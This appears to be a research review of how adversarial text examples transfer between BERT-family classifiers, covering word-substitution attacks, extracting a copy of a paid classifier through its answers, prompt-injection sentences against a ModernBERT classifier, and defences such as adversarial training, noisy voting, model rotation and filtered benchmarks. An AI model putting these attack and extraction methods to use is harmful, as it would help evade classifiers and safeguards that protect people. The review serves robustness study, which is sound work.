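Two BERT classifiers that differ only in their seed share the same pre-trained weights, tokeniser, training texts and labels. Any of these could give them the same weak spots. The transfer rate between the two classifiers cannot show which ones matter, because the pair shares all four. Comparing models that share only some of them can narrow down the cause.

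| Pair of models | Pre-trained weights | Tokeniser | Training texts | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and a word-based LSTM | different | different | same | same |
| BERT base and BERT large | different | same | same | same |
| A BERT service and a BERT trained on its answers | same | same | different | the service's answers |
| A RoBERTa service and a BERT trained on its answers | different | different | different | the service's answers |
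| Versions of one ModernBERT-based classifier | same | same | partly the same | partly the same |

### Models that share only the task data

Three teams attacked BERT and tried the resulting texts on older networks that read whole words. The older networks were an LSTM for reviews and, for entailment, ESIM, an LSTM-based network that compares two sentences. The teams also attacked them and tried those texts on BERT. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler, and Li, Ma and colleagues (*BERT-ATTACK*, 2020) used BERT-Attack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack*, 2022) used a beam search, which keeps the ten edited versions with the smallest margins at each step, while TextFooler keeps only one.

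The table gives the tested model's accuracy on the transferred texts, so lower accuracy means more transfer. IMDB is a set of long film reviews.

| Attack | Data | BERT's examples on the older network | The older network's examples on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | IMDB (LSTM) | 85.1% | 87.9% |
| BERT-Attack | IMDB (LSTM) | 78% | 83% |
| Beam search | Yelp (LSTM) | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| TextFooler | SNLI (ESIM) | 54.6% | 59.3% |
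| BERT-Attack | MNLI (ESIM) | 59% | 60% |
| Beam search | MNLI (ESIM) | 65.1% | 72.6% |

Liu and colleagues also list BERT's accuracy on its own examples, which is 0.0% because they kept only texts that BERT had misclassified. The other two papers leave that table cell blank. Testing a second BERT there, trained the same way but with a different random seed, would have measured the same-recipe baseline directly.

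TextFooler's edits to IMDB reviews transferred very little. The LSTM classified 89.8% of the original reviews correctly and 85.1% of the edited ones. The true drop in accuracy may be slightly larger, because the LSTM probably does better than its average on reviews that BERT got right.

In every row, BERT did better on the older network's examples than the older network did on BERT's. Part of this gap existed before any edits. In the BERT-Attack experiments, ESIM classified 76.2% of unedited MNLI pairs correctly and BERT 85.1%, so BERT's drop to 60% was larger than ESIM's drop.

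Jin and colleagues conclude that examples made against BERT transfer best because BERT is the most accurate model. Their figures support this in only one of four direct comparisons. On IMDB, for example, the LSTM's examples cut a convolutional network's accuracy to 74.9%, while BERT's cut it only to 84.1%. The LSTM and the convolutional network used the same pre-trained word vectors, which might explain this result. But the convolutional network's examples lowered the LSTM's accuracy only about as much as BERT's did (to 84.9% and 85.1%, respectively).

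Adversarial examples from TextFooler and BERT-Attack transferred much better on entailment than on film reviews. Text length is one possible reason. The sentence that TextFooler edits in SNLI has eight words on average, while an IMDB review has 215. Two classifiers that read eight words must rely on mostly the same ones, but they can rely on different words in a long review. Liu and colleagues found more transfer on Yelp reviews than on MNLI, which is the opposite pattern, although they describe their result as consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding for TextFooler.

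Some of the transfer on entailment probably occurs because the edits damage the text. When Li, Ma and colleagues asked people to label MNLI pairs, accuracy was 90% on the originals and 70% on the edited versions. On IMDB it fell only from 91% to 85%. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a sentence about a kid in a red hat who is running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running." An attack that replaces "kid" with "girl" therefore changes the correct label, and models that change their answer in response are not making a mistake.

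Transfer between the same models also depends on the attack used. In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) attacked BERT and a bidirectional LSTM by replacing words with others that a hand-built dictionary breaks down into the same basic units of meaning. They report that their examples transferred better than those of the earlier attacks they tested.

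### Two sizes of BERT

BERT base and BERT large have separate weights, but Google pre-trained them on the same text, and they split words into the same pieces. If some weaknesses come from pre-training, the two models should share more weaknesses with each other than with an LSTM. Li, Ma and colleagues measured transfer between the two BERT models and between BERT and an LSTM.

| Model tested | Data | Accuracy on examples made against the LSTM or ESIM | Accuracy on examples made against the other BERT |
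|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | MNLI | 60% | 45% |
| BERT large | MNLI | 59% | 43% |
| BERT base | IMDB | 83% | 71% |
| BERT large | IMDB | 87% | 86% |

On MNLI, examples made against one size of BERT were clearly better at fooling the other size than examples made against ESIM. Heavier editing cannot explain this, because the attack changed 21.7% of the words to fool ESIM and only 7% to 9% to fool either BERT. The source of the replacement words cannot explain it either, since every attack used a pre-trained BERT base to propose them. The two sizes therefore seem to share weaknesses on this task, though they share no weights. Their similar pre-training, common tokeniser and similar design are all possible causes.

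The results on film reviews give weaker support. Examples made against BERT large worked well on BERT base, but examples made against BERT base fooled BERT large hardly more often than those made against the LSTM.

### Universal attack texts and frozen embeddings

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (2021), Li, Liu and colleagues tried to separate the weaknesses of a model's pre-trained part from those of the classifier on top of it. They used word vectors, or embeddings, from three sources: BERT's last layer and two older collections, GloVe and FastText. They froze these vectors and trained three small classifiers on each set: an LSTM, a convolutional network and a single layer of self-attention, the mechanism BERT uses to relate words to one another.

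They then made universal attack texts against the LSTM classifiers and tried them on the others. These texts are triggers like those of Wallace and colleagues, each aimed at one chosen wrong label. Because some classifiers resist every attack, they report a normalised rate:

normalised transfer = (success rate of the transferred text on the target) ÷ (success rate of a text made directly against the target)

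If transferred texts fool a model 6% of the time and direct attacks fool it 14% of the time, the normalised rate is 0.43.

Adversarial texts made against the LSTM with BERT embeddings transferred far better to other classifiers with BERT embeddings than to those with GloVe or FastText. On Yelp, the normalised transfer rates were 0.67 and 0.70 with BERT, 0.15 to 0.37 with GloVe, and at most 0.10 with FastText. On SST-2, a set of short film reviews, they were 1.16 and 1.56 with BERT and at most 0.10 with the others. But texts made with FastText on SST-2 worked almost as well on GloVe classifiers as on FastText ones.

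Normalising makes some small effects look large. Direct attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time on the Yelp self-attention classifier with BERT embeddings, so its normalised rate of 0.70 corresponds to an actual success rate of 7% or less. A normalised rate above 1 means that transferred text succeeded more often than text made for the target, which suggests the direct search was weak.

These classifiers also differ from ordinary BERT classifiers because their embeddings are frozen. Fine-tuning changes all of BERT's weights, which could weaken or strengthen a flaw from pre-training. The results show that classifiers can inherit a weakness from the pre-trained part, but not how much of it remains after fine-tuning.

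Li, Liu and colleagues also found that the universal texts for LSTMs and convolutional networks often contained words strongly linked to the target label in the training data. "Horrible", for example, appears 4,158 times in the Yelp training data, and 4,136 of those are in negative reviews. When the researchers tried the five words most closely tied to the target label in SST-2, each fooled the LSTM 10% to 20% of the time and the convolutional network 10% to 50% of the time, but none fooled the self-attention classifier.

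From this, Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that self-attention protects against such shortcuts. But five words and a one-layer network are weak evidence for a claim about BERT, and Yuan and colleagues' word-count rules did fool BERT on some texts. The two teams also disagree about what affects transfer most. Li, Liu and colleagues emphasise pre-trained embeddings, while Yuan and colleagues found that tokenisation mattered most, followed by architecture and then embeddings. They could both be right, because Li, Liu and colleagues tested a few words that must work on many texts, while Yuan and colleagues tested edits tailored to a single text.

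### Copying a model through its answers

*Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (He, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can query a BERT classifier sold as an online service but cannot see its weights. The attacker sends the service many texts and receives a probability for each label. The attacker then fine-tunes the public version of BERT on those texts, using the service's probabilities in place of human labels. This produces a copy that the attacker can attack without querying the service again.

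The researchers built the services themselves, using AG News, Yelp, US reviews from the website Trustpilot, and blog posts on ten topics. The attacker's texts came from other collections, such as Amazon reviews. When the attacker sent a service as many texts as it had been trained on, the copies were 0.2 to 8.9 percentage points less accurate than the services. At Google's prices at the time, that many queries would have cost from $7.10 for the blog posts to $520 for Yelp.

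He and colleagues ran several attacks on the copies, including TextFooler and one that used the copy's gradients to find the most influential words and then misspelled them. They counted how many of the resulting examples the services misclassified.

| Attack on the copy | Size of the attacker's training set | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | same as the service's | 27.5% | 17.3% | 18.5% | 34.7% |
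| TextFooler | five times larger | 27.1% | 21.9% | 24.9% | 64.4% |
| Misspellings | same as the service's | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| Misspellings | five times larger | 47.3% | 43.3% | 53.6% | 76.5% |

The TextFooler rows compare separately fine-tuned BERTs that started from the same public weights, which was not enough to make most of the examples transfer. On three of the four datasets, fewer than 30% of the examples that fooled the copy also fooled the service. The rate may be even lower if we count only errors caused by the edits. The AG News service misclassified 5.5% of ordinary test texts, and if its 18.5% transfer rate includes those errors, the edits caused errors on only about 14% of the texts it had classified correctly.

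These rates could be higher or lower than those for a reseeded pair. The copy was trained on different texts, which should reduce transfer. But unlike a reseeded model, it was also trained on the service's probabilities. These can reflect chance effects of the service's training run, which could increase transfer.

A test of two possible defences shows how much the service's output probabilities affect transfer. When the service returned only its top label, the copy had less information about the service, but it still learned from the same texts and started from the same weights. The table gives the transfer rates for the misspelling attack.

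| What the service returned | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probabilities | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| Top label only | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |
| Smoothed probabilities | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% |

Withholding the probabilities lowered transfer by 8 to 15 points, although the copy's accuracy on AG News hardly changed (90.5% to 90.0%). Unlike a label, a probability indicates how far a text is from the decision boundary as well as which side it is on. Smoothing spreads the probability more evenly over the labels and makes differences between very confident answers easier to see, which may be why it increased transfer. The labels on the training texts can therefore affect which weaknesses two models share, even if the models are about equally accurate.

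He and colleagues also varied the size of the service and of the copy on AG News, again with misspellings.

| | Copy is BERT base | Copy is BERT large |
|---|---|---|
| **Service is BERT base** | 47.5% | 37.2% |
| **Service is BERT large** | 42.7% | 59.3% |

Adversarial examples transferred to the service at an average rate of 53.4% when the copy was the same size as the service, and 40.0% when it was the other size. Both averages include each size equally often as service and as copy, so the 13-point gap is not due to one size being easier to fool or producing stronger examples. Models of the same size share both their pre-trained weights and their exact design, so the gap estimates the combined effect of the two. The estimate is rough because each rate behind these averages seems to come from a single pair of training runs.

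When the service used RoBERTa or XLNet and the copy was BERT base, between 27.7% and 36.4% of the misspelled examples still transferred. These pairs have different pre-trained weights and different tokenisers. Their weaknesses could overlap because the copy was trained to imitate the service's answers, or because misspellings in important words cause errors in almost any classifier. The researchers would have needed another BERT trained on the same texts with human labels to tell these two explanations apart.

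### Changing the training data and the seed

In a November 2026 preprint, Khan and P compared six versions of Laya, a classifier built on ModernBERT, a newer encoder than BERT. Laya takes a text, a question and a list of named answers, and gives each answer a probability. The researchers tested all six versions on the same 566 items. Some attacks added a sentence to the text to steer the answer, such as a command or a claim that an expert had already confirmed it. Others kept the wording but changed individual characters.

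The table gives average attack success rates, counting only items that the model answered correctly beforehand. None of the six versions was trained on the exact wordings used in these sentence attacks.

| Version of the classifier | Sentence attacks | Character edits |
|---|---|---|
| Released model | 60.7% | 29.5% |
| Another released variant | 56.8% | 28.1% |
| The researchers' fine-tune | 36.8% | 27.0% |
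| Same fine-tune, another seed | 34.5% | 27.3% |
| Fine-tune with added non-English texts | 24.7% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tune with 761 added rows containing injected sentences | 3.6% | 27.0% |

For sentence attacks, the training data mattered much more than the seed. Changing the seed lowered the average by 2.3 points, while adding the 761 rows lowered it by 33 points. The 1.1-point gap between seeds mentioned earlier is the average over all 13 attack types.

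More training alone does not explain the improvement. In a separate experiment, the researchers added 761 unchanged copies of existing rows, and sentence attacks still succeeded 34% of the time. When they inserted commands into those rows, the success rate fell by 30 points. Inserting a wrong answer's name without a command lowered it almost as much. The classifier evidently learned something more general than to ignore particular phrases, perhaps that the mere appearance of an answer's name in the text is not evidence for that answer.

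Two models that start from the same pre-trained weights can react very differently to the same kind of attack if one has seen suitable examples in fine-tuning. Reseeded models are fine-tuned on the same data, and their similar averages suggest that the general level of vulnerability depends little on the seed.

Models trained from different seeds can have similar average failure rates but fail on different texts. If two seeds each fail on 35 of 100 texts and their failures are independent, only about 12 texts will fool both. Khan and P report a correlation of +0.95 between the success rates of 45 attack strings on the released model and on their own fine-tune, and infer that attacks made with the public weights could plausibly transfer to private fine-tunes. The strings rank almost identically on the two models, but the correlation doesn't show whether each string works on the same items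 in both.

The researchers also wrote the strings by hand instead of optimising them against one version, so we would expect a small difference between seeds here even if the overfitting view is correct.

The researchers calculated that an attacker who chose the best of 34 strings for each item would succeed against their fine-tune 87% of the time, compared with 23% for an average string. They stored each model's answer to every attacked item, so they could run a closer test by checking how many of the strings chosen on one seed also work on the other.

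Other weaknesses of the preprint are that language models wrote all the texts and labels and that every version uses the same encoder. The abstract also lists a second seed among the runs not done, although the paper reports results for one. It may mean second seeds of the models trained on attacks, which the researchers never ran, according to the limitations section.

### Character edits and the tokeniser

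Character edits had almost the same average effect on all six versions of Laya (27% to 30%), so the cause is probably something they all share. Fine-tuning did little to remove it. When Khan and P trained a model on texts with typos, capital letters, invisible characters and letters from other alphabets, the success rate of such edits fell by only 5.8 points, and the success rate of other character edits fell by 3.7 points.

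The tokeniser is a likely cause. An invisible character inside a word can make it split one familiar unit, or token, into several rare ones. The researchers measured how much each of 16 character edits increased the number of tokens, and compared this with the share of correct answers lost. The rank correlation was between +0.93 and +0.96 for the three versions they report. Their own fine-tune lost 72% of its correct answers under the most damaging edit, and 2.6% under one that hardly affected the tokens.

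All six versions also share the ModernBERT weights, so these experiments cannot separate the tokeniser's effect from the network's. Still, if BERT learned little about the fragments of a broken-up word in pre-training and nothing about them in fine-tuning, two BERTs with different seeds will probably both lose the information that the original word carried.

Synonym swaps depend less on BERT splitting words into pieces, because many replacements are ordinary words. Li, Ma and colleagues tested a version of BERT-Attack that skipped every word that BERT splits. It cut BERT's accuracy to 7.1% on Yelp and 14.7% on MNLI, compared with 5.1% and 11.9% for the full attack. Attacks that favour rare replacements, such as TextFooler, may rely more on split words.

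## Replaying old attacks and attacking the new model afresh

A classifier that resists old adversarial texts may still be as easy to attack as the one it replaced. If two BERT classifiers differ only in their random seed, a fresh attack should succeed equally often against both, averaged over many pairs, because neither seed is special. This holds even if few of the old edits transfer, though the new attack may use different substitutions.

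### Fine-tuning BERT again

Mein, Hartman and Morris (2020), in *FireBERT*, measured how well old TextFooler edits work on a newly fine-tuned BERT. They generated adversarial texts against the BERT base classifiers that Jin and colleagues had released for MNLI and IMDB. They then fine-tuned their own classifiers from the same pre-trained weights, with their own training settings and their own split of the 50,000 IMDB reviews. The table also includes a classifier they trained to resist attacks, using extra versions of the training texts with words swapped for near-synonyms.

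| Task | Classifier | Accuracy on original texts | Accuracy on the old adversarial texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Released BERT (attacked) | 84.3% | 2.9% |
| MNLI | New BERT, ordinary training | 83.3% | 50.1% |
| MNLI | New BERT, added synonyms | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| IMDB | Released BERT (attacked) | 90.6% | 0.2% |
| IMDB | New BERT, ordinary training | 90.5% | 82.7% |
| IMDB | New BERT, added synonyms | 90.0% | 87.2% |

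With ordinary training, the new BERT misclassified half of the adversarial texts on MNLI and only 17.3% on IMDB. It probably misclassified some of these texts even before they were edited. If it was wrong on the originals at its usual rates and stayed wrong after the edits, the strict transfer rates would be about 40% and 9%. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because a second BERT should make fewer errors than usual on texts that the first one got right.

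On IMDB, adversarial reviews made to fool one BERT fooled a second BERT only slightly more often than they fooled an LSTM, which has a different architecture. The new BERT here classified 82.7% of the adversarial reviews correctly, compared with 85.1% for the LSTM in Jin and colleagues' experiments, although the two studies used different samples of reviews.

Mein and colleagues conclude that TextFooler overfits to the model it attacks. Their results are good evidence for this, but TextFooler also stops editing a text as soon as that model misclassifies it. Stopping there could cause much of the drop in success when the old attacks are replayed on the new model, even if the edits affect both models in mostly the same way.

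Replaying old attacks can also make a defence look more effective than it is. On IMDB, ordinary fine-tuning alone raised accuracy on adversarial reviews from 0.2% to 82.7%, and adding synonyms brought it to 87.2%, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 95% of the gain. On MNLI, it accounts for 61%. Testing a defended model on another model's adversarial examples therefore requires an undefended, newly tuned model for comparison.

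Mein and colleagues did not run a fresh attack on the new, ordinarily trained classifiers, but *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports fresh attacks on BERTs with different training histories. TextFooler succeeded 66.7% of the time against a BERT trained on one dataset, and 66.2% and 64.1% of the time against BERTs that had first been trained on another dataset. A second attack, a2t, succeeded 25.4% of the time without the extra training and either 19.0% or 33.0% of the time with it, depending on the dataset.

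### Training on the attack's own examples

Adversarial training is a more direct attempt to remove the vulnerability. The researcher gives the correct labels to texts that fooled the model, adds them to the training data, and fine-tunes the pre-trained model again. Di Giovanni and Brambilla tried this with their strings of random words. They ran the EFSG search against BERT base five times and trained one new classifier on each resulting set of strings. Accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall. They then tested each classifier on the four sets it had not been trained on.

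The retrained classifiers misclassified 46% of these strings on CoLA and 45% on MRPC, compared with 99% and 97% for classifiers that differed only in their seed. Unlike the FireBERT results, this comparison separates the effect of the added examples from the effect of a new training run. Training on one set of strings helped against others. The retraining may have worked partly because it included random word strings labelled "ungrammatical", which are rare or absent in the original CoLA data.

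On MRPC, none of the old strings passed the high-confidence threshold on the retrained classifiers. But all five sets used the same fixed sentence, and every added pair containing it was labeled "not a paraphrase". A classifier could therefore learn to give that label to any pair with the sentence. To check this, Di Giovanni and Brambilla tested strings generated for three other fixed sentences. The retrained classifiers still did better than ordinary ones, but by a smaller margin.

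Fresh searches gave different results on the two tasks. On CoLA, the average score of the strings rose similarly against retrained and ordinary classifiers, so the classifier that resisted about half of the old strings was roughly as easy to attack as before. One new string, "all students the mailer believed holiday wanted left lost", shares "students" and "the mailer" with a string found before retraining, but lacks "the phrase", which appeared in all three earlier samples. The search may have exploited what remained of the weakness after retraining, although the shared words could also come from a common starting string.

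On MRPC, the fresh search found no string above the threshold for the retrained BERT. It also found none for BERT large and RoBERTa, which had no adversarial training, so this result alone doesn't show that retraining helped. The retrained BERT had the lowest average scores, which is better evidence that it did.

Hauser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with TextFooler. They attacked the training texts, collected 103,026 adversarial examples for AG News and 179,335 for Yelp, and fine-tuned new BERTs on the original and adversarial texts together. They also tried a more compute-intensive method, which makes new adversarial examples throughout training. The table gives the success rates of fresh TextFooler attacks on the finished models.

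| Training | AG News | Yelp | Training time, AG News | Training time, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.99% | 90.47% | 19 minutes | 32 minutes |
| Added stored adversarial examples | 56.20% | 95.12% | 45 hours | 57 hours |
| New adversarial examples throughout training | 34.54% | 59.52% | 160 hours | 108 hours |

Training on stored adversarial examples protected the model substantially on AG News but not on Yelp, where the attack succeeded more often than before. Hauser and colleagues suggest that the Yelp examples were less useful for training because Yelp reviews are easier to attack. On Yelp, 26% of the examples changed only one or two words of the original, compared with 11% on AG News. TextFooler replaced an average of 16% of the words on Yelp and 24% on AG News. A model trained mostly on small edits may learn little about the larger edits that a new attack can use.

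The explanation is plausible, but Hauser and colleagues did not test it. They could have done so by, for example, training on only the heavily edited Yelp reviews. The increase of nearly five points on Yelp is too large to come from the choice of 1,000 test texts alone, but each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the random seed could account for part of the change.

An old adversarial example can stop working while the attack that produced it still succeeds. Suppose an attack can replace "excellent" with any of three words, which lower the model's margin by 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3. It chooses the most damaging one, and a researcher then trains the model on the resulting example until that replacement lowers the margin by only 0.2. Replaying the old edit now has 88% less effect. But a new search finds the second replacement, which still lowers the margin by 1.4, so the attack is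 only 12% weaker.

Making new examples during training addresses this problem, because when the model stops responding to one replacement, the next round of examples uses another. This method protected better than stored examples on both datasets. The comparison isn't entirely fair on AG News, where this method trained for 12 passes through the data and the stored-example method for only two. On Yelp, Hauser and colleagues ran out of computing time before training finished. Their own method of random synonym substitution, which needs less computation, did better there, with an attack success rate of 29.79%.

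Training on stored TextFooler examples also did little to protect against other attacks. On Yelp, a version of PWWS restricted to closer synonyms succeeded 33.26% of the time before the training and 33.09% after it. BERT-Attack, restricted in the same way, succeeded 49.53% of the time before and 47.61% after.

### Voting over noisy versions of a text

Mein and colleagues also ran fresh TextFooler attacks on their defended MNLI classifiers. One defence was the training with added synonyms. Another left the classifier unchanged but made eight versions of each input, adding random noise to the vector for the most important word each time, and averaged the classifier's scores. The last column gives the share of correct answers that the attack turned into errors.

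| Classifier | Accuracy before the attack | Accuracy under fresh attack | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released BERT | 85.1% | 12.7% | 85% |
| Added synonyms in training | 82.0% | 31.6% | 61% |
| Vote over noisy versions | 77.7% | 46.3% | 40% |
| Both defences | 74.3% | 54.5% | 27% |

The model trained with added synonyms kept 80.0% accuracy when Mein and colleagues replayed old adversarial examples, but only 31.6% when TextFooler could search for new ones against it. The noisy vote did better under fresh attack, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by 7 to 11 points. A related method, which takes a vote over versions of the text with actual words replaced, reduced accuracy on ordinary film reviews to 51.8%, barely better than guessing.

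Mein and colleagues suspect that the noise works by changing the classifier's scores from one query to the next. TextFooler uses small differences in score to rank words and choose replacements, and random noise can hide those differences. An attacker who knew this could submit each text several times and average the scores, which TextFooler does not do. The 54.5% therefore measures the defence against an attack that does not adapt to it.

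All eight votes in this defence come from one fine-tuned model, so the experiment does not measure how much an ensemble of separately fine-tuned BERTs would help. The earlier model of shared and private damage gives a rough estimate. With 70% of the variance shared and ten candidates per word, the attacker's best substitution does about 1.05 damage to an ensemble of five reseeded models and 1.2 to a single model. With a margin of 3.0, the attacker needs three substitutions in both cases. Even an unlimited number of reseeded models would lower the damage only to about 1.0, because the shared part remains.

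The same ensemble would seem more robust against edits taken from one outside model. Each substitution would do only 0.84 of damage, so three would not be enough. Testing the ensemble only on old examples would therefore show a benefit that largely disappears when the attacker searches against the ensemble itself.

### Rotating the model

A defender can also keep changing the model, so that an adversarial example made against one instance is run on another. BERT can be fine-tuned quickly enough to make this practical. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) describes a system that replaces its pool of models after a set number of queries with a new pool prepared in advance.

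How well rotation works depends on what the attacker can do between changes. TextFooler needed an average of 166 queries per film review against BERT, so a limit of 1,000 queries would allow about six attacks on each pool. The adversarial texts might fail on the next pool, but an attacker who wants one review to pass a filter today has already succeeded. Rotation is more useful against someone who collects working examples to reuse or sell later.

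An attacker may not need to query the new model. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that if a system chooses among only a few known models, such as three to six, a single example could mislead all of them. For BERT, the attacker could fine-tune several copies from the public weights and craft examples against all of them at once, which should make the examples more likely to fool the unseen model.

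*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) tested this kind of defence on ensembles of neural networks. A fixed ensemble failed completely when the attacker optimised examples against it. Drawing another ten networks at random from a pool stopped the attack if the examples had only just crossed the decision boundary. Adding random noise to the networks' weights gave some protection against examples pushed further across, but lowered accuracy on ordinary data. TextFooler's examples usually lie just past the boundary, so random selection should work well against replayed ones. An attacker could respond by continuing the search after the first error.

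Later work found that random selection often fails when the attacker plans for it. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) presents an attack designed for randomly selected models and concludes that the robustness reported for such ensembles gives "a false sense of security". *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) notes that adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence, have often defeated earlier randomised methods.

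A defender who chooses a model's learning rate by replaying old adversarial examples could make the model easier to attack directly. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) studied single models, ensembles and models trained across several machines. Lowering the learning rate improved robustness against transferred examples by up to 64%, while raising it improved robustness against attackers who query the model by up to 28%. They also report that searching over several training settings can improve both kinds of robustness together, especially for the distributed models.

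*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), which studies combinations of defences against language model jailbreaks, notes that defences robust to a fixed set of attacks have repeatedly failed once attackers optimised against the deployed system. Its experiments therefore use adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence, except for one defence that was too expensive to test this way.

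*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) reports TextFooler attacks on ensembles that classify a text by voting over randomly masked versions of it. The researchers ranked words by their effect on the base model, because ranking them by their effect on the full vote would have taken too much computation. They assumed that the same words mattered to the ensemble. The attack is therefore partly transferred, and a search that used the ensemble's own ranking might do better. To help the attack succeed, they also dropped TextFooler's sentence-similarity check, which makes the altered text more likely to change the original meaning.

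None of these studies tests rotating separately fine-tuned BERTs against a word-substitution attacker who can query each new model. The prediction that rotation would fail in that case is based on the symmetry between seeds, the earlier success rates of fresh attacks, and how randomised defences have performed in other settings.

### Test sets built from one model's failures

Low transfer also biases a benchmark against the model used to build it. Suppose two BERTs are equally robust, and a fresh attack succeeds on 850 of 1,000 texts for each. A researcher publishes the 850 adversarial texts that fooled the first BERT as a test set. The first BERT scores 0% on it. If 40% of the examples transfer, the second scores 60% and appears far more robust. The FireBERT results on IMDB are a real case, with scores of 0.2% and 82.7% for two classifiers that are about equally accurate on ordinary reviews.

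Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, examined this bias with 18 pre-trained models and four datasets. They used AFLite, an algorithm that removes easy examples from a dataset without editing the remaining texts. They ran it separately with each model as the *adversary*, the model that determines which examples count as easy.

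AFLite partly fine-tunes the adversary and uses it to turn each text into a vector. It then trains many simple classifiers on random subsets of those vectors and removes the test examples that most of the classifiers get right. Several rounds of this leave only the examples that are hard for classifiers built on that adversary. Phang and colleagues then tested fully fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on those examples.

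Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for every model. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, where guessing would get about 33%. When the tested model and the adversary came from the same pre-trained weights, the tested model never rose in the ranking, and it fell several places in nearly every case, apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall.

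The tested models and the adversaries came from separate training runs, so the penalty carried over from one fine-tuned instance to another through their shared pre-trained weights. This supports the shared-weakness view. But AFLite selects existing texts that many simple classifiers get wrong, which should exclude most errors peculiar to a single decision boundary. The result shows that instances of one pre-trained model tend to fail on the same ordinary texts, and is weaker evidence that edits an attacker fits to one instance transfer to another.

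Rankings also changed when the adversary was an unrelated model. On MNLI and SNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% with the strongest adversaries, so a few examples could reorder them. Human annotators also agreed least on the remaining examples. Some may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or mislabeled, in which case a model's rank would depend partly on disputed answers.

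Phang and colleagues found a similar penalty in ANLI, a dataset of sentence pairs people wrote to fool a particular model. In the two rounds written against RoBERTa large, most models performed at chance, but RoBERTa large performed well below it. They recommend testing many models and not using adversarial examples to judge the model used in selecting them. They also suggest combining several adversaries, which should spread the penalty but would require more resources and not remove the disputed labels.

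A fixed test set can also become too easy for models that have trained on it. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten models that detect harmful prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, scored 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but 33.8% on new ones. Young suspects that its training data included public test prompts. The new prompts may also have been harder, but another model, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, scored only 6.5 points lower on them.

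### Keeping only examples that fool several models

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid dependence on one model by filtering for transfer. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five language tasks and combines 14 kinds of attack. For the automatic word-level attacks, they generated examples against a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. They kept an example only if it also fooled the other two and changed no more than 15% of the words. At least four of five human annotators also had to choose the original label.

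Few examples passed the checks. TextFooler's success rate fell from 95.4% to 9.0% on SST-2 and from 61.5% to 1.6% on MNLI. The checks for transfer and for the number of changed words together removed about 60% to 80% of all examples. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two in that figure, so it doesn't measure how often transfer failed.

They then tested large models, using new random seeds for BERT and RoBERTa so that neither was the exact model used to generate the examples. The last column shows the average over the tasks for TextFooler examples only.

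| Model | Average score on ordinary GLUE | Average score on AdvGLUE | Accuracy on TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, new seed | 85.8 | 33.7 | 42.0% |
| RoBERTa, new seed | 91.4 | 50.2 | 56.5% |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 43.1% |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.0% |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.7% |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 65.1% |

A BERT with a new seed misclassified about 58% of the TextFooler examples that passed the filter, all of which had already fooled a BERT. This is unusually direct evidence on transfer between seeds, and bad text cannot explain the errors, because annotators had confirmed the labels. The filter favours examples that transfer, so the rate would probably be lower for unfiltered examples with equally light edits. The new BERT may also have misclassified some of the texts before they were edited.

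Wang and colleagues point out that ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa, although they generated no examples against ELECTRA. They take this as evidence that the benchmark exposes weaknesses shared across models. ELECTRA's low average comes entirely from two of the five tasks, MNLI and RTE, and it matched or beat RoBERTa on the other three. On RTE it scored 23.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

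The new seeds do not remove the bias that Phang and colleagues describe, because the BERT and RoBERTa under test still share pre-trained weights with the models used to select the examples. RoBERTa lost 41 points between GLUE and AdvGLUE, while T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa lost 32 to 34. But ELECTRA, which was not used in the selection, lost 51 points, so RoBERTa's larger loss than those three models is only weak evidence of unfairness to RoBERTa.

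Filtering for transfer also limits which weaknesses AdvGLUE can detect, because it discards edits that fool only one model. These include the edits that a fresh attack would find most easily against a new model. A high AdvGLUE score shows that a model lacks many of the weaknesses that BERT and RoBERTa share, but the model could still have others of its own.
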